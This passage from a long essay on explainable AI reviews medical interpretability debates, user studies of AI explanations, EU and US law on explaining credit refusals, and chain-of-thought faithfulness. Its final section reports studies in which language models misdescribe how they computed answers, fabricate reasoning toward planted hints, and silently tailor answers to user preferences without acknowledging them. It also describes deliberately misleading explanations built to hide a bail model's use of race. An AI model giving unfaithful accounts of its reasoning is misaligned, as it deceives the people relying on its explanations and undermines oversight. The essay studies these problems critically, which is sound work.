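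London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because patients are harmed if a less accurate diagnostic system misses more cases. He also doubts that doctors meet the standard critics set for machines. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for someone's age and other illnesses may be relying on associations she cannot state, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Zerilli makes a similar comparison and concludes that machines should give the kind of reasons people give. London thinks such reasons are often rationalizations, and that we learn little from them about how reliable a person or a machine is.

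London also reinterprets the correlation between asthma and recovery from pneumonia. Standard care for asthmatic patients with pneumonia is aggressive, and a model that gives them a low risk of death is correct about what happens under that care. It becomes dangerous if a hospital uses it to decide who can do without that care. London thinks a readable model may even encourage this mistake, because people can see the association and take it for a cause. He proposes approving each model only for particular uses, much as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions. Developers would test the model on several datasets and then in trials against standard care, and hospitals would keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

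Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that it was a "false hope" that current methods could explain decisions about individual patients. They recommended thorough validation on data from both the original source and elsewhere. A doctor who sees a heat map over part of a lung will probably assume that the model found what she would have looked for there.

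Writers on explainable AI often suspect that explanations mainly reassure people. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and his co-authors consider the supposed advantages "fool's gold" because the opaque model still makes the decision. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes developers using post-hoc explanations to restore confidence in models applied to patients unlike those in the training data, although the explanations are unstable and have limited fidelity.

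Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, extends the argument beyond medicine. For Shen, deciding whether to trust a model means estimating

$$P(\text{the model does the job} \mid \text{evidence about its behaviour})$$

where the user has specified the cases, the tasks and what counts as success. Someone who can run the model at will can gather this evidence without looking inside. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop. Shen argues that being able to run the model is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither. This separates the two more sharply than simple models allow, since anyone who can read the three CORELS rules can also run them in her head. Shen also concedes that interpretability can reduce the amount of test data needed, and that it helps when people cannot fully specify what they want from a model.

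### The patient who is not average

A test result describes many cases together. If a group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the test cases and the model's accuracy for that group is $A_g$, its overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_g w_g A_g$$

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a rare lung condition. It could be right about 940 of the other 980 patients but only 10 of those 20, and still score 95% overall. A doctor treating someone with the rare condition should not rely on the 95%. Testing the model separately on patients with the condition would give only a rough estimate of its accuracy for them, since 10 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 27% and 73%. Shen acknowledges that developers usually train models to minimize average error, while each user cares about cases like their own.

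Even a reliable accuracy figure for the right group of patients would not show whether the model's output for a particular patient was based on good reasons. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* finds current explanation methods somewhat unsatisfactory, but still argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output so that they can evaluate it. For example, a doctor who knew that a blood test had been mislabelled could disregard a risk score if she learned that it depended on that test, which an accuracy figure would not show.

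*The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in improving health care* adds that performance metrics alone cannot ensure fairness. The lender that refuses everyone from one neighbourhood, for example, might have a model that predicts defaults very well in every test and still refuses people for a reason most of us would reject.

These are good reasons to want true information about individual cases, but weaker reasons to want a heat map or a list of weights, which may get the case wrong. The doctor could rerun the model with the blood test corrected to see whether the score changes, which is still testing, but on one patient rather than many. London's argument is therefore strong against unchecked explanations but much weaker against a short statement confirmed by rerunning the case.

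The argument for relying on testing fits medicine better than lending or parole. A patient mainly wants to recover, and a trial can measure whether patients like her do. A refused loan applicant may also want to know that the lender treated her fairly, which she can't learn from any measure of the lender's losses. The lender also can't fully test its refusals, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

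Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge of lethal prejudice differently. They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that a designer who wants clinicians to use the system has reason to respect that preference, since an accurate tool saves nobody if doctors ignore it. But the same reasoning would favour any explanation that persuaded doctors to use the tool, whether or not it was faithful. Clinicians also may not have this preference. *To explain or not to explain?* reports the opposing claim that they care more about getting usable information from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how the source produced it, provided someone has validated the system.

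### How to tell whether an explanation helps

Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, treat transparency as a relationship between an algorithm and its users, not a property of the model. Designers therefore have to test whether an explanation works on its intended users. That doesn't make fidelity optional, but one could go further and ask why fidelity should matter if doctors who see the explanation make better decisions. Gilpin and colleagues object to simplifying an explanation to win trust, but their objection doesn't answer this question, because the aim here is good decisions.

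Much depends on what counts as helping. People may say they understand a system better, or trust it more, and decide no better than before. Suppose a system is right in a share $a$ of cases. People accept its answer in a share $c$ of the cases where it is right, and replace it with the correct one in a share $r$ of the cases where it is wrong. Their own accuracy is then

$$ac + (1-a)r$$

An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the system will raise $c$ and lower $r$. If the system is usually right, overall accuracy may still go up, so the explanation would seem to help even though people had become worse at catching errors.

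In an early experiment, published in 2013, Todd Kulesza and colleagues studied understanding rather than accuracy. They showed 17 people explanations of a music recommender that varied in soundness, or fidelity, and in completeness. Completeness helped people understand the recommender more than soundness did. But when soundness was very low, people found the explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. Because the 17 people were split among several versions, the results are only suggestive. They are weak evidence against the assumption that people always prefer shorter explanations, though someone who wants better song recommendations has more reason to study the system than someone who wants to know why she was refused a loan.

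### When people can check the answer themselves

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied fidelity directly. Participants played a social media manager looking for offensive tweets. Each person judged 15 tweets alone, then judged them again with help from a classifier that classified about 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets correctly. Some participants saw the four words that most influenced the classifier highlighted, others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlighting. The researchers recruited 327 people and analysed the answers of 286, about 32 in each of the nine groups.

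When the classifiers received only the highlighted words, they repeated their original answer for at least 97% of tweets if the highlights were faithful and for 72% to 77% if the words were random.

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did, and no explanation raised the trust people reported. For the classifier with 76% accuracy, random highlights lowered average trust from 2.6 without highlights to 2.2, while faithful highlights left it at 2.6. For the one with 97% accuracy, either kind of highlighting lowered trust from 3.0 to 2.7. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expected human-like reasons and were disappointed to see statistical ones.

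People's behavior differed from what they reported. When the classifier that was 97% accurate made a mistake, people who had been right on their own switched to its wrong answer 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none. Faithful highlights did the most harm in those cases, perhaps because sensible-looking words made a wrong answer more convincing. The figures are shaky, since each participant had only about one chance to make this error with this classifier, and the researchers call the measure ambiguous. They also conclude that explanations could not trick people into trusting a bad classifier. That conclusion holds for the one they tested, which was wrong 97% of the time about something participants could judge for themselves, but participants might have missed a subtler fault.

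Explanations did much better in a recent experiment on verbal reasoning. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. One group of 20 saw only its answers. The others also saw its written explanations, explanations by human experts, or the probability it gave to each option. Participants earned money for each correct answer.

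| Support | Accepted a correct AI answer | Corrected a wrong AI answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group that saw the AI's explanations did better than the AI's own 60% accuracy. The explanations led people to accept more of the AI's right answers and correct more of its wrong ones, so they did more than persuade people to agree with it. Still, more than half of the AI's errors went uncorrected. The study had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much any of the support improved on unaided reasoning. The evidence is also stronger for the advantage in accuracy than for the advantage in correcting errors, because Cohen and colleagues compared the groups' accuracy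 pair by pair but report only an overall test for corrections. The statistic for that test is exactly the same as the one for accuracy, which looks like a misprint in one place or the other.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) similarly reports that explanations citing specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12% in a question-answering task.

These results are the best support for the view that an unfaithful explanation can be acceptable if it is useful. The LSAT study did not test whether ChatGPT-5's explanations described how it had reached its answers, but this hardly mattered for the students' purpose, which was to find the right answer. They could check each step against the text of the question. An explanation used this way is an argument for an answer, and a good argument remains good even if the model reached the answer some other way. Fidelity matters much more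 to someone assessing the grounds for a decision.

### When people have to take the explanation on trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested that kind of assessment with law students who had at least some familiarity with bail decisions. They first asked 47 students what a bail model should and should not use. Nearly all said it should leave out race and gender and include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and left out the other two factors. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of three simpler explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

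| What the students saw | Race and gender shown | Jail terms and missed court dates shown | Agreement with the model | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each version had only about ten readers, so 9.1% is probably one person. The differences are still very large, and they appeared even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students' reasons for their answers confirmed that they were mostly looking for race and gender.

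The result is awkward for Zerilli. The explanation that 88% of its readers accepted was readable and used considerations that any bail judge would recognize. It matched the model on 98.2% of cases not used to build the explanation, so it met his requirement to predict new cases far better than chance. Yet it hid the fact that would have led most of these readers to reject the model. Rerunning the model with a defendant's recorded race changed would have revealed the omission, but checking the explanation's predictive accuracy would not.

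Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with the remaining six of the original 47 students, who could ask for different explanations, including how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people can't establish much, but the result suggests that a reviewer is safer choosing her own questions than relying on an explanation chosen by the model's owner.

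Explanations can be unhelpful even when no one intends them to deceive. Before the LSAT experiment, Cohen and colleagues ran two studies with visual puzzles called RAVEN matrices, in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing panel. In the first, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and once more after seeing its explanation, which was either a paragraph of text or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence, measured on a five-point scale, changed little when they saw the answer, from 3.66 to 3.61, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

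In the second study, 100 students worked in five groups of 20. The group without AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The AI was right 60% of the time. Adding text, heat maps or probabilities to its answers did not significantly change the students' accuracy.

Students who read written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. These figures don't prove that fluent explanations hide mistakes, because the August 2026 revision of the paper describes the differences in correction among the four groups as not statistically significant (p = 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). The study doesn't show that the explanations were harmless either, since with 20 people in each group and four AI errors per person, it could easily have missed a real effect.

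Written explanations helped with the LSAT but not with the puzzles. One possible reason, which Cohen and colleagues raise, is that students had to translate sentences about the puzzles back into shapes before they could test them, whereas an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words. But the written explanations for the puzzles also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may have been worse. Because both the task and the model differed, the comparison is consistent with the idea that explanations help when people can check them, but doesn't prove it.

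Medical images are a harder case because even an expert may not be able to tell what a highlighted region means. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be a cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps accompanied the predictions.

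The researchers also showed the clinicians deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Heat maps should have been most useful here, since they could help clinicians notice that a model was relying on the wrong information. The biased models reduced accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, and the difference of 2.3 points (after rounding) was not significant. This is discouraging because finding faults had seemed the use of explanations least open to criticism. LIME exposed the wolf classifier's reliance on snow because anyone can recognize snow. Clinicians working through one case at a time apparently could not recognize a bias from coloured patches on an X-ray, though an engineer comparing hundreds of maps might have.

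### Finding out who was right

People may misuse explanations partly because they don't read them closely. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without assessing its content. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The paper recommends making users do some work before they accept a recommendation, such as saying why it might be wrong. A company that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction would probably never choose such a design.

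Feedback seems to matter more than any feature of the explanation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on repeated conversations with an AI adviser. People learned to discount a bad adviser only if the researchers told them the correct answers. Without this feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Being right gave the adviser an advantage only in interactive conversations with people already confident of the true answer.

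With experience, people can learn to use an AI's stated confidence even when it is misleading, as long as it is misleading in a consistent way. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants predicted whether an AI's answer was correct from its stated confidence alone. They improved over repeated trials even when the AI was overconfident, and even when higher confidence meant that it was more likely to be wrong.

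This favours London's emphasis on outcomes, but it also shows that testing the model alone is not enough. In the first puzzle study, the researchers told students that the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet the students got only about half the puzzles right after seeing its answers. A hospital that knows its model's accuracy still does not know how accurate its doctors will be when they use it. London's proposed trials would measure this if the doctors used the model as they would in practice, along with any explanations it gave.

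Such a trial might also show that people should intervene less often. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy among the students shown probabilities would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, without any explanation, if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second and kept their own answer otherwise. This calculation reuses the same students' answers, so the rule still needs to be tested with new students. The rule would also miss errors that the model makes confidently, and ChatGPT-5 often made such errors on the LSAT questions.

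People affected by automated decisions seldom get this kind of feedback. A radiologist may eventually learn whether a shadow was cancer, but the applicant with three missed payments sees only one decision and will never find out whether the lender was right about her. She can't learn from experience when to believe the lender's explanations, so someone else needs to have checked the one she gets.

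## What the law requires an explanation to contain

An applicant who can't check a lender's explanation depends on what the law requires the lender to include. The relevant rules cover personal data and AI in the European Union, and credit in the United States. European data law and American credit law both require the explanation to be true to the decision the lender actually made, but neither requires it to be close to exhaustive, so lenders have considerable choice about which true things to tell people.

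### A refusal over €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organization makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. The leading ruling on that phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

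The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" and argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. It also gave her a score showing very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the law. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information, although the agency had told her nothing new. She took the city to court.

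The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. For a score made up of points, the first four items would be the whole scorecard. Rudin's group could easily have supplied them for its credit model.

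### True to the decision, but not exhaustive

The Court of Justice combined several of the Vienna court's questions into whether CK could demand "an exhaustive explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied". Its answer omitted the word "exhaustive". A company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", and must do so concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company must still provide an explanation when its system is complex.

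The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be faithful but does not require it to be complete. In the loan example, "You missed payments" could satisfy the ruling, but "Your income is low" could not. A printout of every parameter in a neural network would be faithful and complete, but it would fail the Court's test because nobody could understand it.

The Court based its answer on what people need the information for. The GDPR lets them give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons behind it. This is close to Zerilli's argument that an explanation should contain what someone needs to assess the decision. But he also tolerates idealized explanations that predict well, and the Court's phrase "actually applied" leaves little room for those.

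The law is less clear on whether an explanation must be faithful to the model's computation or only to its outputs. The phrase "procedure and principles" suggests the computation. But the Court added that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find an explanation transparent and intelligible enough if it told the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce by rerunning the model on different data, even if nobody can interpret the model. If national courts accept such explanations, a company can comply without explaining how its model computed the result.

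They would need to accept it carefully, because counterfactuals that each change a single detail can all be true and still leave out every ground for a refusal, as they did for the applicant with three missed payments. Because the Court emphasized understanding the reasons, the lender should have to report the combinations of changes that would have led to approval.

Under the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which does not bind the Court, adds "how they have been used". This slightly stricter version fits the rest of the judgment better, because a list of inputs would hardly describe a procedure.

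### Who can check the explanation

The Vienna court had also asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can verify it, because it worried that companies could otherwise give false explanations without being caught. The Court of Justice did not answer this question separately, and it did not give CK the means of verification the expert had proposed. It noted that she could check her personal data under another part of the same article. If the agency's real profile of her differed from the one it had sent, she could demand the real one and an explanation of how the agency had produced it.

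If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law precludes an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. An authority that has the formula could also test the company's explanation against it, but the Court only required it to balance the interests, so whether the test is done will depend on the authority.

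CK had grounds for suspicion because the agency's information contradicted the refusal. If the agency had instead sent her a low score and attributed it to her address, the explanation would have seemed plausible, and she would have had no obvious reason to challenge it even if it was false.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organization for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act must classify the system as high-risk, as it does most credit scoring systems. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

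The phrase "main elements" shows that the explanation need not be exhaustive. The article doesn't expressly require it to be true, although a court would hardly accept a false explanation as meaningful. Explaining the system's role could require information that no post-hoc method supplies, such as whether a loan officer weighed the score or simply followed it.

Compliance guides written before this summer, such as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, give 2 August 2026 as the date the article starts to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, has complicated the position. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did not change Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act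 became generally applicable.

But the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems such as credit scores as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so the right probably has little or no practical effect before then. The Omnibus sets no separate date for Article 86, so this is an inference from reading the provisions together, and a court could read them differently.

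Many older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended transitional rule, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use by the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private bank that made no significant changes to its old scoring model might therefore never have to give its customers an explanation under Article 86, though it could still have to give them one under the GDPR.

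### Principal reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had to explain refusals since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Shanklin and colleagues use this duty as the case study for their work on fidelity metrics. A lender that refuses credit, or makes certain unfavourable changes to existing credit, must send an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every principal reason but can leave out minor factors, and it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

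A short list suits one purpose of the notice, which is to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve their application or correct an error. The official interpretation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The other purpose is to discourage discrimination. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their grounds, which works only if the stated grounds are the real ones. A lender whose model refuses everyone from one neighbourhood could not comply by citing an applicant's missed payments and omitting the neighbourhood, even though missed payments would have been a good reason for refusal.

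The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, took the position in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew the circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. In April 2026 it also removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, whatever the lender intended.

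Shanklin and colleagues point out that none of this changed the statute, the notice requirement or the official interpretation they rely on. Lenders with complex models must therefore still give accurate reasons, although the agency has withdrawn its most explicit statement of that requirement. Accurate notices probably matter more now that the effects test is gone, since they were meant mainly to discourage lenders from treating people differently because of who they are, which Regulation B still prohibits.

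### How the Wells Fargo procedure picks reasons

Regulation B prescribes no single method for choosing the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, Nair and colleagues, proposed one for machine learning models, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand. Several measures of credit history, for example, become one factor.
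2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors, using Shapley values.
4. Put the factors with the largest shares in the notice.

The score is the log-odds of default, $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the applicant won't repay. If $\phi_g$ is the share of factor $g$ and the notice has room for $k$ reasons, the procedure selects

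$$N^{*} = \arg\max_{|N|=k} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in N} \phi_g$$

It calculates the shares in the same way as the earlier table of six orders. A notice with one reason would therefore cite missed payments for both lenders in the loan example, although missed payments were enough for only one of them to refuse the loan. The notice would be true in both cases, and the regulation lets lenders omit that difference.

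Shanklin and colleagues ask what would justify two choices in the procedure, the first being the reference profile. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to the log-odds for each percentage point of available credit a person uses and subtracts 0.2 for each year of credit history. An applicant uses 80% of her available credit and has a two-year history.

| Reference profile | Share for credit use | Share for short history | Reason in a one-reason notice |
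|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 10%, 20-year history | 3.5 | 3.6 | Short history |
| Uses 30%, 6-year history | 2.5 | 0.8 | Credit use |

If the second profile is close to the cut-off for approval, it is more useful because it points to a debt she could pay down, while the other leaves her to wait. Nair and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a very favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every input, but they also discuss reference profiles closer to the cut-off.

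Shanklin and colleagues think the law supports a reference close to the cut-off. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and it is supposed to show where she fell short of qualifying. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares her with the average of people who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. The other compares her with the average of all applicants, so the law favours a close reference but does not require one.

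The law gives even less guidance about factors that matter only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The total is 9.5 above the reference. The last column below also assumes that the lender refuses anyone more than 6 above the reference.

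| Factor | Shapley share | Drop if she corrects this factor alone | Result of that correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 5.5, approved |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 | 5.5, approved |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 6.5, refused |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.0, refused |

A notice limited to two reasons would cite delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either alone would not get the applicant the loan, but correcting her credit use would. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Listing four reasons would solve the problem here because there are only four factors, but real models may have many more.

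Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. Those effects add up to 13.5, more than the whole gap, because they count the joint penalty twice. And if a penalty applied whenever either of two factors was bad, and both were, correcting one would achieve nothing, so this ranking would give neither any credit. Dividing the gap is sensible if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for it. Regulation B neither adopts nor rejects that meaning, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open.

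### Letting the lender choose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for meeting the law's transparency goals in adversarial contexts, where the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests, as a lender and a refused applicant often do. If several explanations of the same decision are defensible, the lender can choose whichever is hardest to contest.

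The Wells Fargo procedure gives a lender several ways to influence which reasons appear in a notice. A lender that did not want to discuss how it treats credit use could choose the reference with a 20-year history. It could also change how it groups the inputs. Suppose three measures of credit history each contribute 1 to the gap and inquiries contribute 2. Inquiries rank first if the lender lists the measures separately, but credit history ranks first, with 3, if it combines them. Each of these notices would cite a factor that the model scored. The difficulty is deciding what the lender left out and whether it was a principal reason, and the regulation is vague on this point.

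This objection is stronger in one respect than Rudin's claim that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, because it applies even when the explanation is true. For the same reason, it also applies to readable models. A lender with a readable model of several hundred rules could choose which of the applicable rules to mention, and Zhong, Chen and Rudin would even let it add irrelevant conditions. But an auditor with access to a readable model can see all the rules and notice the selection. With a black box, the auditor has to try different references, groupings and methods to discover how much the stated reason depends on them.

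More recent work partly supports both sides. Shanklin and colleagues cite Bordt and colleagues' warning that providers may choose explanations that are difficult to contest, and their own analysis shows how much the Wells Fargo procedure leaves undecided. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, also writing in 2026, would replace a right to explanation with a right to moral justification, although the lender would still choose what to say first.

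Shanklin and colleagues' treatment of the reference profile suggests that post-hoc methods can still be of some use in a dispute, because the purpose of a notice can rule out some of the choices. A regulator could go further and require lenders to fix their reference, grouping and ranking rule before they see any applications. Lenders could then no longer pick a convenient explanation for a particular applicant, but they could still pick a procedure that tends to produce convenient explanations. Someone would therefore have to approve the procedure too, and Regulation B currently leaves the choice of procedure to the lender.

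## When a language model writes its own explanation

A lender that used a large language model to assess applications could ask it to explain a refusal and get an answer in clear prose, without having to choose a reference profile or a ranking rule. Language models learn from text in which people often give reasons, so their explanations are readable whether or not they are complete or faithful.

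### Reasons written before and after the answer

Suppose the lender gives the model the file of the applicant with three missed payments. The model writes "Refuse." When the lender asks why, it writes "She has missed three payments." This explanation is post hoc in the strict sense. The model had already produced the decision, so the explanation cannot have affected it.

The model could instead write out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought, and then give the decision. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the reasoning becomes part of the input to the decision and can change it. A chain of thought is therefore more than a post-hoc explanation, but it can still be unfaithful, because the decision may in effect have been fixed as "Refuse" before the model wrote the first step.

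*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of a model giving a false account of its own computation after the fact. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, added 36 and 59. The model combined features that calculate with features that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying, as children learn at school. That description would help someone check the sum, but it misreported how the model had computed it.

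### Planting a hint

Researchers can rarely trace a model's computation like this, so the standard test compares the model's answers to a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the model's answer to C, researchers check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test of such explanations in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' chains of thought never mentioned the position and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

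In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave hints to models trained to reason at length before answering, and the models usually did not acknowledge them. Given a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4", one model made up arithmetic that led to 4. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, a 2026 review, puts the rates in the same experiments at "well under 20%" across six kinds of hint.

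In another study that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a specialized reasoning model. The rate also depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the model could have solved a puzzle unaided, a helpful hint may have made no difference, and an explanation that left it out may have been accurate.

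In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 more recent models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They planted cues to the user's preferences instead of an answer. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cues indicated that the user was liberal or conservative. The model received either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which it had to infer the preference. The cues appeared either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to it, rather than just mentioning the preference.

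All 15 models stated such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when it came through the tool rather than the user's message. The gap between the message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, although the cue was worded the same way in both. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for only seven of them, in some cases because they became less open about preferences in the user's message. The gap would matter to a lender because an applicant's details would probably reach the model as documents.

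Gema and colleagues calculate how often a model follows a preference silently:

$$\text{silent following} = \text{share of answers that follow} \times (1 - \text{share of those that state the decision})$$

If half of a model's answers follow the preference and 40% of those state the decision, 30% of all its answers follow the preference without stating the decision. Some of these may be coincidences, because answers followed the preference between 43% and 58% of the time in each condition, about what one would expect if the models ignored it and their answers split evenly between the two sides. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue. They also relied on another language model to judge the chains of thought. A second judge found more stated decisions for every model, but the main pattern was the same.

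The newest commercial models are harder for outsiders to test because many show users only a summary of their reasoning. Anthropic describes the reasoning of its 2026 model Opus 4.8 as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This is the company's assessment of its own product, and it concerns what the model does after reasoning, not how it computes its answers.

### Is an unmentioned hint a falsehood or an omission?

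Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They were responding to the common assumption that a chain of thought is a way to interpret the model. By their estimate, 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them this way. They call a chain faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the answer depends on its steps, and it includes all the relevant causes of the answer. A chain that omits a hint that influenced the answer fails the last condition.

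Other chains fail because the answer doesn't depend on the steps. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144. The model still answered 12. In another case, a model gave the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning a correction. They suggest that such mismatches arise because a network runs many processes in parallel, while a written argument can follow only one line at a time. They acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models.

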